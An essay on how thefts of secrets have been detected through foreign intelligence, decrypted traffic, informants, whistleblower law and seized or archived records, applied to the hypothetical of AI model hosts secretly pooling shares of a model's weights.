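An intelligence service that can get into the thief's own computers can read the files and screens there without breaking any codes. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had done this to a Russian hacking group known as Cozy Bear. The Dutch had entered the group's network in the summer of 2014 and had also taken control of a security camera in the corridor outside its office, which let them compare the people going in with known Russian intelligence officers. When the group attacked the US State Department that November, the Dutch saw it and warned the Americans while the attack was still going on. The public learned about the Dutch operation a little over three years later.

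According to sources cited by American newspapers in October 2017, Israeli intelligence broke into the network of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in about 2014. There the Israelis saw Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's software to search customers' computers for American secrets. The Israelis also found NSA hacking tools on the network and told the NSA, which traced the leak to an employee who had taken the tools home and put them on a computer running Kaspersky's software.

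Kaspersky denied helping any government spy. It said that its antivirus program had flagged the tools as malicious, as it would any hacking software, and uploaded a copy for analysis, and that the company then deleted the copy. This would explain why the tools were on Kaspersky's systems, but it would not show that Russian intelligence ever had them.

Both stories rely mostly on unnamed officials. The Dutch officials had a success to advertise, and the American officials spoke a month after their government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. Even so, no one disputes that Kaspersky, a Russian firm, had NSA tools, and the company itself announced in 2015 that sophisticated intruders had been in its network.

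In both cases, the owner learned of the theft from another country's service, which could have kept quiet. The Israelis were in Kaspersky's network because they were interested in the company, and they happened to find the NSA's tools there. A foreign service might likewise come across pooled model weights while spying on one of the hosts for other reasons. But it would have less reason than the Israelis to warn the owner, since it could copy the weights and use them itself.

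Timing also limits this channel, because an intruder sees only what is on the network during the break-in. Someone who has stored intercepted messages can return to them whenever methods improve.

### Traffic recorded now and read later

The US Army kept Soviet telegrams for years before anyone could read them, and an intelligence service can do the same with encrypted internet traffic. Ordinary internet encryption uses a short secret key rather than a one-time pad. Two computers agree on the key, usually through a public-key method such as RSA or elliptic curves, and then encrypt everything else with it. These public-key methods depend on mathematical problems that take too long to solve with known techniques. An RSA public key, for instance, contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. Someone who has recorded the whole conversation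 can wait until the problem becomes easier to solve.

How much a broken RSA key would reveal depends on how the computers used it. In older systems, the user's computer encrypted each conversation's secret key with the server's RSA key and sent it to the server, so an attacker who factored one number could decrypt every recorded conversation with that server. Most current systems use RSA only for signatures, which prove the server's identity, and create a new secret key for each conversation by another method. An attacker who later broke the RSA key could impersonate the server but could not decrypt the recordings.

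In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results on 1024-bit RSA keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, reports that in the first project two AI agents repeated an earlier laboratory attack that forges a signature. They cut the computing needed from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 years, mainly through better code. The calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. But the attacker must first get the signing device to process about four billion chosen inputs, and the attack does not recover the private key, so it is of no use to someone who has only recorded messages.

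The other result matters more for stored traffic because it concerns factoring many keys. Factoring one 1024-bit key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years. The new method begins with a preparation that takes about as much computation as factoring one key, after which each further key takes about a thirtieth of that. Factoring 100 keys would then take as much computation as factoring about 4.3 of them separately. A service with an archive of old recordings would have many keys to factor, since 1024-bit keys were common on websites until about 2013. So far the saving is only predicted by a mathematical model, as nobody has implemented the method.

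Neither result breaks the RSA keys in normal use today, which have at least 2048 bits. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that these remain secure. By the usual US ratings of key strength, a 2048-bit key is about four billion times as hard to break as a 1024-bit one, so a thirtyfold saving would barely weaken it. US standards had also stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys long before DeepMind's work.

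Other findings may affect current encryption. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The government bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they did not name the systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the public hints. One cryptographer infers from the government's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Another has heard from a source he trusts that one such curve is "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are still impractical. If these hints are right, the findings matter for recordings of encrypted conversations, because computers often use elliptic curves to agree on a new key for each conversation.

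Large quantum computers would break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Present ones are too small and make too many errors, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, but recent research suggests that capable ones could arrive sooner than many scientists had predicted. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its newer encryption standards, which it designed to resist quantum computers, and urges organisations to adopt them much faster. Adopting them will protect only future messages, because a company, like the KGB after 1948, cannot recall what others have already recorded.

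Two hosts that combined their shares of a model over the internet would run this risk. Suppose host A sends its share to host B over an ordinary encrypted connection, and someone records the transfer and decrypts it 15 years later. The share would look like random noise to most people, but the model's owner created it. If the owner had kept a copy, they could recognise the share at once and would have strong evidence that host A had broken its promise.

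Recording the traffic is the least plausible part of this story. The Soviet telegrams were short enough for the army to keep thousands of them in filing cabinets. A share of a small model with seven billion weights, at eight bytes for each number, takes up 56 gigabytes, and a share of a leading model would take up far more. Without prior suspicion, few intelligence services would store that much unreadable traffic between two companies that exchange masked messages all day anyway. The hosts could also avoid the network by handing over a disk.

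## Colleagues, relatives and business partners who report a theft

The Venona analysts needed years to turn telegrams into names, whereas a person who already knows about a theft only has to tell someone. There often is such a person. According to *Treason 101*, someone usually knows or suspects that a spy is at work, because spies have to explain odd journeys and new money, and often confide in a spouse or ask a friend for help. Informants of this sort differ in what they can prove:

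- A participant who confesses can supply names, dates and methods, and may still have instructions or copies. Defence lawyers will argue that the witness is lying to get a lighter sentence.
- A bystander, such as a colleague, has noticed something odd. This may show that the suspect wanted a secret, but seldom that he passed it on.
- A relative or friend can repeat what the thief told them and describe trips and spending, but rarely has any of the stolen material.
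- A would-be buyer who refuses has the offer itself, sometimes with a sample that the owner can compare with the original. The buyer can't tell whether the thief has already sold the secret to somebody else.

### Two warnings about one spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the KGB in about 1968. According to the FBI's account, *The Year of the Spy*, he spied for more than 17 years and compromised at least a million classified messages. He also recruited his brother Arthur, his son Michael and a Navy friend, Jerry Whitworth.

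Walker's wife, Barbara, knew about his spying almost from the beginning. He had moved the family from a tiny trailer to an expensive apartment, and he admitted the spying to her and took her along on a few exchanges, according to The Virginian-Pilot (2020). USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that his Soviet handlers warned him she was the weak link. She often threatened to report him, but did nothing for eight years after their divorce in 1976. In January 1984 she asked a friend for a tarot card reading to help her decide, the friend told LaFraniere and Marcus in *Ex-Wife Agonized for a Year Before Calling FBI*. She telephoned the FBI's Boston office on 17 November (ClearanceJobs, *Codename Wind Flyer*, 2022).

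Barbara Walker's call nearly came to nothing. She had no documents, and she drank throughout the interview that followed. According to Crime Library, a popular true-crime site, the agent thought he was listening to a bitter former wife. But he wrote a report, and a copy went to the FBI in Norfolk, Virginia, where her former husband lived. One of the Walkers' daughters also gave the FBI information. Her father had tried to recruit one of his daughters while she was serving in the Army, so the family could describe that attempt as well as older memories.

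In May 1985 FBI agents followed Walker to a drop site in Maryland and recovered a bag of 129 classified Navy documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Says Spy Ring Goes Beyond Father, Son; More Arrests Likely*. The bag was far better evidence than anything his former wife could offer, but the FBI would have had no reason to follow him without her report.

She did not know that her son, Michael, was in the ring. According to Crime Library, Walker and Michael argued about who should tell her, and each then thought the other had agreed to do it. According to published accounts, she later said she would not have called if she had known. Michael received a 25-year sentence.

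A member of the ring had contacted the FBI six months before Barbara Walker did. By the usual account, the San Francisco office received a letter in May 1984 signed "RUS". The writer said he had spent years passing secret cipher material to the Soviet Union, and he offered to expose the ring in return for immunity. The FBI replied through newspaper advertisements, but he would not meet its agents without guarantees, and in August he backed out. He could have told the FBI much more than Barbara Walker could, but he had given no names, so agents had nobody to watch. Investigators concluded that the writer was Whitworth only after John Walker's arrest. A court later sentenced Whitworth to 365 years in prison.

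### A photographer at a Dutch laboratory

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering laboratory FDO in 1972. FDO did work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Urenco uses ultracentrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the form of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. By the usual account, Khan spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo in late 1974, translating German documents about a new centrifuge, and copied what he read. In December 1975 he travelled to Pakistan and did not come back. The designs and supplier lists he took became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme, and later of a network that sold the technology to other countries.

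Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had become suspicious before Khan left. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) dates each of his warnings. In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague. Nothing happened, so he called her again. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976, while riding in his supervisor's car, he expressed surprise that this colleague was seeing information about enrichment equipment. He kept his remarks vague because he knew the supervisor and Khan were on good terms.

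In September 1976, nine months after Khan left, the parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service. This time Veerman said specifically that Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had received several offers of a free trip to Pakistan.

The following summer Veerman showed FDO's management a new letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of classified items. Veerman later told the BVD that a director had said the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978.

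A German television programme made the affair public in March 1979. The BVD interviewed Veerman twice that summer, and he gave its officers Khan's original letters. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

A BVD note from September 1976 confirms the main point of Veerman's account, that the company's directors and the security service had a detailed report from him about two and a half years before the public heard anything. Some of what he said in later years is doubtful. He spoke of about 30 interviews with the BVD and the police, while the BVD's file records three with its own officers. His account of how long he was questioned as a witness in 1983 varied from one day to three.

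Listening to Veerman might not have stopped Khan. By September 1976 Khan was in Pakistan with the designs, so only the anonymous calls of 1975 could have come in time. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said in 2005 that the BVD already knew about Khan and that the CIA had asked it not to intervene. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), a page from the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), repeats his account. If Lubbers was right, the people Veerman was warning already knew about Khan and had decided to wait.

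A report therefore exposes a theft only if it reaches someone both able and willing to act. The secretary could do little with a call from a stranger, and the directors could act but had a company to protect. Veerman, who died in February 2021, waited until July 2020 for the Dutch whistleblowers authority to find it likely that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports. *Vragen van het lid Van Raak (SP)* (Van Raak and Ollongren, 2020) records that the interior minister acknowledged the finding in her answers to parliament.

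### An anonymous letter to DuPont

The American chemical company DuPont has the most competitive process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, sold the process to Pangang, a Chinese company. *United States v. Liew* (Owens, 2017), a US appeals court opinion, describes how the theft came to light. Liew met two former DuPont engineers, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, in 1997 and hired both as consultants. He signed a first contract with Pangang in 2005 and another, worth $17.8 million, in 2009.

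Two consulting firms that reviewed the project for the buyer, Pangang, in 2009 were the first outsiders to recognise DuPont's technology. They concluded that it came from DuPont's Edgemoor plant in Delaware and advised Pangang to consult lawyers "to avoid any possible delays". They had better evidence than Veerman did in 1975, but they owed loyalty to a client that wanted the plant built, and the work continued.

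DuPont heard in 2009 that Liew's company might be using DuPont's information. In August 2010, about five years after the first contract, it received a specific accusation. An anonymous letter said that Liew and his employee John Liu had "embezzled DuPont technology and sold it to China". The letter was not proof, but it gave DuPont specific people to investigate. Liu also worked for the oil company Chevron, which interviewed him and searched his work computer after DuPont contacted it. DuPont sued in April 2011. The FBI searched homes, offices and a safe deposit box, and found material on DuPont's process and a binder of Liew's notes from his conversations with Spitler. With this evidence, prosecutors did not need the letter's author as a witness.

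Two people inside the scheme could have told DuPont much more. DuPont agreed to drop its case against Liu if he cooperated, but he withheld the names of Maegerle and Spitler. He later explained that he had wanted to "honor [his] promise" to Liew, who had also told him that naming the two men would not be good for his family.

Spitler confessed only after the investigation had reached him. He met prosecutors several times and was due to plead guilty, but he killed himself in the week he was to sign the agreement. A jury convicted Liew in 2014 without hearing from Spitler. Three years later the appeals court upheld much of the verdict but sent the case back so that a judge could read the FBI's rough notes of Spitler's interviews, which might have helped the defence.

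Elizabeth Bentley, the Soviet courier who went to the FBI in 1945, is a better example of a participant who exposed a theft, because she came forward before anyone had charged her.

### A rival that refused to buy

In May 2006 PepsiCo received a letter in a Coca-Cola envelope. The writer called himself Dirk, claimed to be a senior Coca-Cola employee and offered confidential information for sale. According to published accounts, PepsiCo gave the letter to Coca-Cola, which called in the FBI. An undercover agent paid $30,000 in cash for documents and a sample of an unreleased drink, and Coca-Cola confirmed that they were genuine.

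"Dirk" was Ibrahim Dimson, who did not work for Coca-Cola. His source was Joya Williams, an administrative assistant at the company's headquarters. Security cameras filmed her putting papers into her bags. The FBI arrested Dimson, Williams and a third man on 5 July, about seven weeks after the date on the letter. Williams received an eight-year sentence.

PepsiCo had good reasons to report the offer, since buying the secrets would have been a crime and the letter could have been a trap. A foreign intelligence service has no such reasons, and when one has turned a seller away, any help this gave the owner has mostly been accidental. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying, describes one who threw a package of classified papers over the wall of the Soviet embassy in Washington with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and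 called the fire department, which took the papers away. Russia also gave the FBI a clue by accident in 1993, through its mistaken protest about Robert Hanssen.

Two hosts that pool their shares of a model don't need a buyer, since they can run the restored model themselves. But one host has to propose this to the other. The second host shares the guilt if it accepts, but if it refuses, it can show the proposal to the model's owner, as PepsiCo did when it was offered Coca-Cola's secrets. It can do so before any theft has taken place.

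### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

Whitworth named no one because of his guilt, and Liu kept quiet because of a promise, even when DuPont offered him a way out. Barbara Walker had her children to think of, though she had broken no promise to an employer and had no cipher keys to sell. She learned of the spying in the 1960s but did not report it until the 1980s, after a divorce and years of poverty and heavy drinking. Anyone judging by her silence in the first eight years after the divorce would have thought she was unlikely to report it.

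Rewards may persuade some people. *Treason 101* mentions payments of up to $500,000 for helping to stop espionage, which would have been a fortune to Barbara Walker but might not tempt the staff of an AI company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Members of a group that had pooled a leading model's weights could have more money at stake, and could also go to prison.

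A bystander risks less but could still lose his job. The Dutch whistleblowers authority, Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2026), reports that nine in ten whistleblowers say their employer put them at a disadvantage after they spoke up. People whose employers thanked them have less reason to contact such an authority, so the share among all whistleblowers is probably lower. Even so, a colleague who has heard such stories may decide not to report an odd file transfer.

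### Whether the law would protect a host's employee

Suppose an engineer at host A discovers that her employer has secretly given its share to host B. She took no part and wants to report it. Her protection depends on where she works, what she believes the hosts have done and whom she tells.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has whistleblower rules for "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained very large models. The rules don't apply to a host that only stores or runs other companies' models. Some cloud companies also train very large models, but the rules cover only their employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents. The danger reported must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues say means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, but a broken promise between two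 hosts would not normally be one.

Older laws may serve the engineer better. California protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. A 2016 federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected offence. She would need reasonable grounds to think that the hosts had committed a crime, not just broken a contract. This is easier to argue for pooling than for many of the safety risks that worry AI researchers, which may not be illegal.

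In the European Union, a general whistleblower directive from 2019 has, since August 2026, protected people, including contractors and suppliers' staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office has also taken anonymous reports online since November 2025. But the act makes the company that provides a powerful model responsible for securing it, and does not deal with promises between that company's hosts. The engineer would have a stronger case if the provider had neglected its own security, or if the hosts were offering the restored model to customers without meeting a provider's obligations.

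The bill that best fits her situation, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee. A separate draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a part on whistleblowers. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027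 will lapse.

Grassley's bill would cover almost any employer, so it would not matter that host A had never trained a model. It would protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", and the engineer would only have to reasonably believe she had seen such a lapse. The model would have to be close to the state of the art at the time of the lapse. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

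The U.S. Senate bill, however, offers no reward, and no immunity for someone who helped to pool the shares. It protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employee's own company. It does not protect reports to the model's owner, which has the strongest motive to act and could check a sample of the weights within minutes. To stay protected, the engineer would have to go to an agency such as the FBI and hope that it told the owner.

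## Papers seized in other investigations and archives opened later

Papers can expose a theft even if no informant decides to speak. Investigators may find them while looking for something else, or historians may read them after the secret has lost its value. Owners have learned of thefts they had not suspected from papers found in unrelated investigations. From archives, the public has more often learned of thefts that the authorities had known about for decades.

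### An address book in another engineer's house

In October 2005 FBI agents searched the home of Chi Mak, an engineer at a US naval contractor who was passing technology to China. Several of his address books listed Dongfan "Greg" Chung, a space shuttle engineer at Boeing. This proved little, since the two men could have been friends. When agents interviewed Chung the following April, he said he had met Mak in 1992 through an exchange scholar called Gu.

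The agents searched Mak's home again in June 2006 and found a letter to Chung dated 2 May 1987. *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), the appeals court's opinion, says the letter came from Gu Weihao, a senior official in China's aviation ministry. Gu thanked Chung for earlier information, asked for more about airliners and the space shuttle, and mentioned that he had asked Mak to visit Chung. By Chung's account, he and Mak did not meet until five years later. The agents also found a list of requests for aviation technology. Mak had no access to such technology, so the FBI suspected that the list was meant for Chung.

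That August and September, agents went through Chung's rubbish and found more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. On 11 September they searched his house with his consent and found more than 300,000 pages from Boeing and Rockwell, whose space division Boeing had bought. About 250,000 of these pages were in binders in a storage area under the house. The U.S. Department of Justice (2012) puts the total at more than 250,000.

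Chung had also kept letters, lists of requests and journals. In 1985 he had visited an aircraft factory in Nanchang, where he received a list of more than 45 technical questions. He later sent the factory answers and also supplied 27 design manuals, 24 of them from the division that built the B-1 bomber. The trial judge concluded in *United States v. Chung* (Carney, 2009) that Chung had been a Chinese agent for over 30 years. The search took place about 20 years after he delivered the manuals.

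By then much of this evidence was too old to support charges of its own. Prosecutors could charge Chung only with what he had done since February 2003, and all the surviving letters from Gu were older. They also had no direct evidence that he had delivered anything on his last known trip to China, in December 2003. They charged him with possessing six documents that contained trade secrets, four about an antenna for the shuttle and two about a rocket, and used the old letters to show whom he was keeping them for. He was sentenced to 188 months in prison, and Graber and two other judges upheld the sentence.

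Chung had been slowly getting rid of his collection. He noted in his journals 27 occasions between November 2004 and August 2006 when he threw out "old newspaper". If he had finished before the agents came, they might not have found the six documents.

In the 1987 letter, Gu wrote of sending messages through Mak that "this channel is much safer than others." Using a courier avoided the risk that someone would open the letter in the post, but the letter then stayed in Mak's house for 19 years.

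### A contractor found during the search for another leak

In August 2016 the FBI was trying to find out who had taken the NSA hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers was advertising online. *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2018) explains why agents investigated Martin, a former government contractor. Hours before the files appeared, someone using the Twitter name HAL_999999999 had sent messages asking for a meeting and adding "shelf life, three weeks". Agents traced the account to Martin, who had once had access to the kind of material that was now online.

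The court blacked out the recipient's name. According to a Politico report summarised by Fortune (2019), the messages went to researchers at Kaspersky, who identified the sender and tipped off the NSA. If so, Kaspersky helped expose this NSA leak two years after the Israelis had recovered evidence of a different one from the company.

Agents searched Martin's house in Maryland on 27 August. In the house, his car and an unlocked shed, they found papers and digital files, 50 terabytes in all, dating from 1996 to 2016, according to SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up*. Martin had worked for at least seven private companies on government contracts. He later admitted that he had been stealing secrets since the late 1990s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He kept his security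 clearance for the nearly 20 years that the thefts went on.

He may have had nothing to do with the leak the FBI was investigating. The Shadow Brokers went on publishing after his arrest, and the authorities never publicly linked him to the group. They charged him only with keeping secret material, and his lawyers called him a compulsive hoarder. The judge who upheld the search accepted that the Twitter messages could have been innocent in another setting. They were suspicious because of their timing, which may have been a coincidence.

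Seized originals are strong evidence in court. The judge excluded what Martin said during four hours of questioning at his home because the agents had not told him of his rights, but let prosecutors use the seized material. The Venona messages and Mitrokhin's notes would have been weaker evidence. But finding a stolen file in a shed doesn't show whether anyone else has read it. Prosecutors told the court that in such cases the government often has to treat the material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes it describes.

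Chung and Martin were also unusual among thieves because each kept an enormous collection at home for years. A search would have revealed much less about someone who photographed one document, passed on the film and kept nothing.

### Centrifuge parts on their way to Libya

When the receiver of a stolen secret resells it, the buyer holds a new set of records, as happened when Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Libya. In October 2003 officials removed containers of centrifuge parts from a German-owned ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto. The parts were going from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* counts this as the factory's fourth shipment.

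In *Remarks as prepared for delivery* (Tenet, 2004), the CIA's director said that American spies had penetrated the network over several years, and that the CIA had worked with foreign partners to find and stop the shipment. He was defending the agency's record after its failure to find the expected weapons in Iraq, so he had reason to present Libya as a success. But other officials quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also said that British and American intelligence had known in September that the ship would be carrying the parts. The searchers still missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans reported it.

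By then Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme, a decision it announced on 19 December 2003. American officials disagreed about how much the seizure had influenced that decision. Libya was already negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States, and one official thought losing the parts had sped up the talks.

The Libyans then handed over far more than the ship had carried. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, received a hard drive and two compact discs. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) reports that the discs held full sets of drawings for two types of centrifuge, with instructions for assembling and testing them. Libya also gave up documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon, which it said it had received in late 2001 or early 2002. According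 to HeraldNet, notes included with the blueprints suggested that Chinese experts had advised Pakistani bomb builders for several years. Libya's papers were therefore also evidence of an earlier transfer from China to Pakistan.

Dutch officials had known about Khan's original theft since the 1970s, so the Libyan material mainly showed what he later did with the designs. He first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008), and Libya bought its first information from him after further meetings between 1989 and 1991. The public therefore learned of the sales more than 12 years after they began. Western intelligence agencies knew sooner, but Tenet did not say when they first entered the network.

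The inspectors also examined the machines and found traces of enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment. Much of this uranium was similar in composition to uranium from the country that had supplied the parts, where at least one casing had been in use until 1987. For other periods the inspectors had neither traces nor adequate papers, so they described Libya's account as "not inconsistent" with their findings, meaning that they could not confirm it but had no credible evidence against it.

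### A document that someone may have wanted the CIA to see

By the usual account, a man approached the CIA outside China in 1995 and offered it Chinese government papers. One of them, dated 1988, contained classified details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. American specialists concluded that at least some of the details must have come from secret US sources. This was good evidence of a loss, but the document did not show who had passed on the details or where they had come from.

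Investigators concentrated on Los Alamos, which had designed the W-88 warhead, and on one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. But staff at other laboratories, in the Navy and at several contractors also had access to details of the warhead. Prosecutors charged Lee with copying other weapons files, but never with giving away the W-88. He spent about nine months in jail before pleading guilty to a single count in 2000, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment by the government. Nobody has publicly established who passed on the warhead details.

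The CIA came to suspect that Chinese intelligence had sent the man. It is unclear why China would reveal its own success. It may have wanted the CIA to trust an agent who was really working for China, or to know that Chinese warheads were catching up, or it may have included the document by mistake.

Even if China chose the papers, the United States could rely on part of their contents, because its weapon designers could check the warhead details against their own records. But the designers could not use those records to confirm the date on the document or learn why the courier had brought it. An intelligence service that selects what to hand over can leave out whatever would identify a useful source and include details that lead investigators to the wrong laboratory.

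Former KGB officers misled historians in a similar way. In memoirs published in the early 1990s, they described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus. According to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), Perseus never existed. The officers were protecting Theodore Hall, who was still alive and not yet publicly known as a spy, by giving Perseus a biography that did not fit Hall. The release of the Venona telegrams in 1995 exposed the deception by letting outsiders compare them with the memoirs.

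### A medal for George Koval

George Koval was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932. By the usual account, he returned to the United States in 1940 as a GRU agent. The US Army drafted him and, unaware of his work for the GRU, assigned him to the atomic bomb project, where he worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later in Dayton, Ohio. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948 and died in Moscow in 2006.

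The FBI investigated George Koval in the 1950s and questioned his former colleagues, but did not make the case public. His spying became public in November 2007, more than 60 years after he had joined the Manhattan Project, when the Kremlin announced that President Vladimir Putin had made him a Hero of the Russian Federation.

Russia had reason to exaggerate the value of its own spy's work when it gave Koval the award, and historians have treated its claims about his contribution to the Soviet bomb with caution. His identity was easier to check. Once Russia had named him, researchers knew which American files to request, and those files and his former colleagues could confirm that a George Koval had worked at those sites.

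### Oscar Seborer in two archives

There was no such announcement about Oscar Seborer. He was an Army technician at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, and in 1951 he left the United States with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. The four settled in East Germany and later in Moscow under the name Smith. Nobody was investigating either brother for espionage when they left.

The FBI learned about him from Jack Childs, an informant who carried money and messages for the American Communist Party. Childs knew Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1955 Needleman wanted Childs to find out through Canadian communists whether the brothers were still alive. To explain why this was important, Needleman wrote four names on a piece of paper, noted beside Oscar's that Oscar had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then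 burned the paper.

Childs told the FBI what he had read, and the bureau also had a microphone in Needleman's office. It could not investigate openly, because Needleman would have wondered who had talked. A relative had written to the State Department, worried about the missing travellers, and the FBI used her letter as a pretext for a few interviews. It went on protecting Childs and his brother Morris, also an informant, for another 25 years.

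In 2011 the bureau released tens of thousands of pages about the Childs brothers' work, a few dozen of which contained the story of Oscar Seborer. Klehr and Haynes pieced it together with the help of notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, had made in the service's archives. The notes, public since 2009, included a 1947 message in which Moscow asked its officers in America to renew contact with a group that included three brothers. The group's organiser had worked at Amtorg. One brother, code-named Godsend, had supplied information from Los Alamos, and Moscow wanted to know whether he could return there.

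The Soviet notes contained no real names for the group, and the FBI had only Needleman's word that Seborer had been a spy, but the two sources fitted together well. Seborer had brothers who moved in the same circles, Needleman had worked at Amtorg, and Seborer had applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos in May 1947, though he withdrew the application a month later.

Historians still don't know what he gave away. In the 1947 message the KGB described the group as hardly used, which is hard to reconcile with Needleman's boast about the bomb. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the group had been supplying the GRU before the KGB took it over in 1945, but their evidence is circumstantial. The FBI has released its files on the Seborers only up to 1956. Oscar Seborer died in Moscow in April 2015, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, four years before historians published his name.

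### The East German card files

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, the HVA, destroyed most of its files when it dissolved itself in 1990. By the usual account, the CIA obtained microfilm copies of the HVA's card index around then, although neither the Americans nor the Germans have fully explained how.

The HVA had divided its records so that a clerk with one set could not both identify an agent and see his work. One set of cards listed people's real names with registration numbers. A second set listed the numbers with cover names. A computer database recorded each incoming report with the source's number or cover name. An investigator who had all three could look up a stolen document in the database, then use the source's number to find the cover name in the second set of cards and the real name in the first. Some tapes of the database had survived the destruction, and German archivists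 made them readable in the late 1990s.

German officials had by then used the cards to find a spy at NATO headquarters. In 1990 a former HVA officer had told them of a source there with the cover name Topas, but he could not identify the person. In 1993 the Americans let German investigators take notes from the cards, and the notes led them to Rainer Rupp, a NATO official who had been passing documents since 1977. He was still working at the headquarters when they arrested him that summer.

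The HVA registered relatives, targets and other people of interest to it as well as agents, so a name in the index does not prove that the person stole anything. Investigators needed the other records, or a confession, to identify the agents.

### What has to survive

| Case | Thefts | Owner had good evidence | Public learned | What informed the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Chung | from the 1980s | 2006 | 2008 | criminal charges after the search |
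| Harold Martin | from the late 1990s | 2016 | 2016 | criminal charges after the search |
| W-88 details, thief unknown | 1988 or earlier, if the date is genuine | 1995 | 1999 | press and congressional reports |
| Rainer Rupp | from 1977, at NATO | 1993 | 1993 | his arrest |
| George Koval | 1940s | 1950s | 2007 | Russian award |
| Oscar Seborer | 1940s | 1955 | 2019 | released FBI files |

Each of these cases depended on a record that someone made or kept, and that survived until someone else searched the place or opened the archive. The thief often had no control over this, and destroying a record does not protect a thief if someone else has a copy. Needleman burned his note, but Childs reported its contents and the FBI filed the report. The HVA shredded its files after others had copied the index.

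Whoever finds the evidence also has to recognise it. Boeing had marked many of Chung's papers as proprietary, and Martin's files had classification markings. The few dozen pages about Seborer were publicly released years before anyone saw their importance.

Two hosts that had pooled their shares of a model would probably keep the restored weights in order to run them, so the weights would be a lasting record of the theft. Officers investigating one host for tax fraud might seize the disks. But the hosts could give the file any name, and the officers would have no reason to compare it with another company's model unless they found an email or a contract on the same disks that identified it. Their warrant also might not allow them to look.

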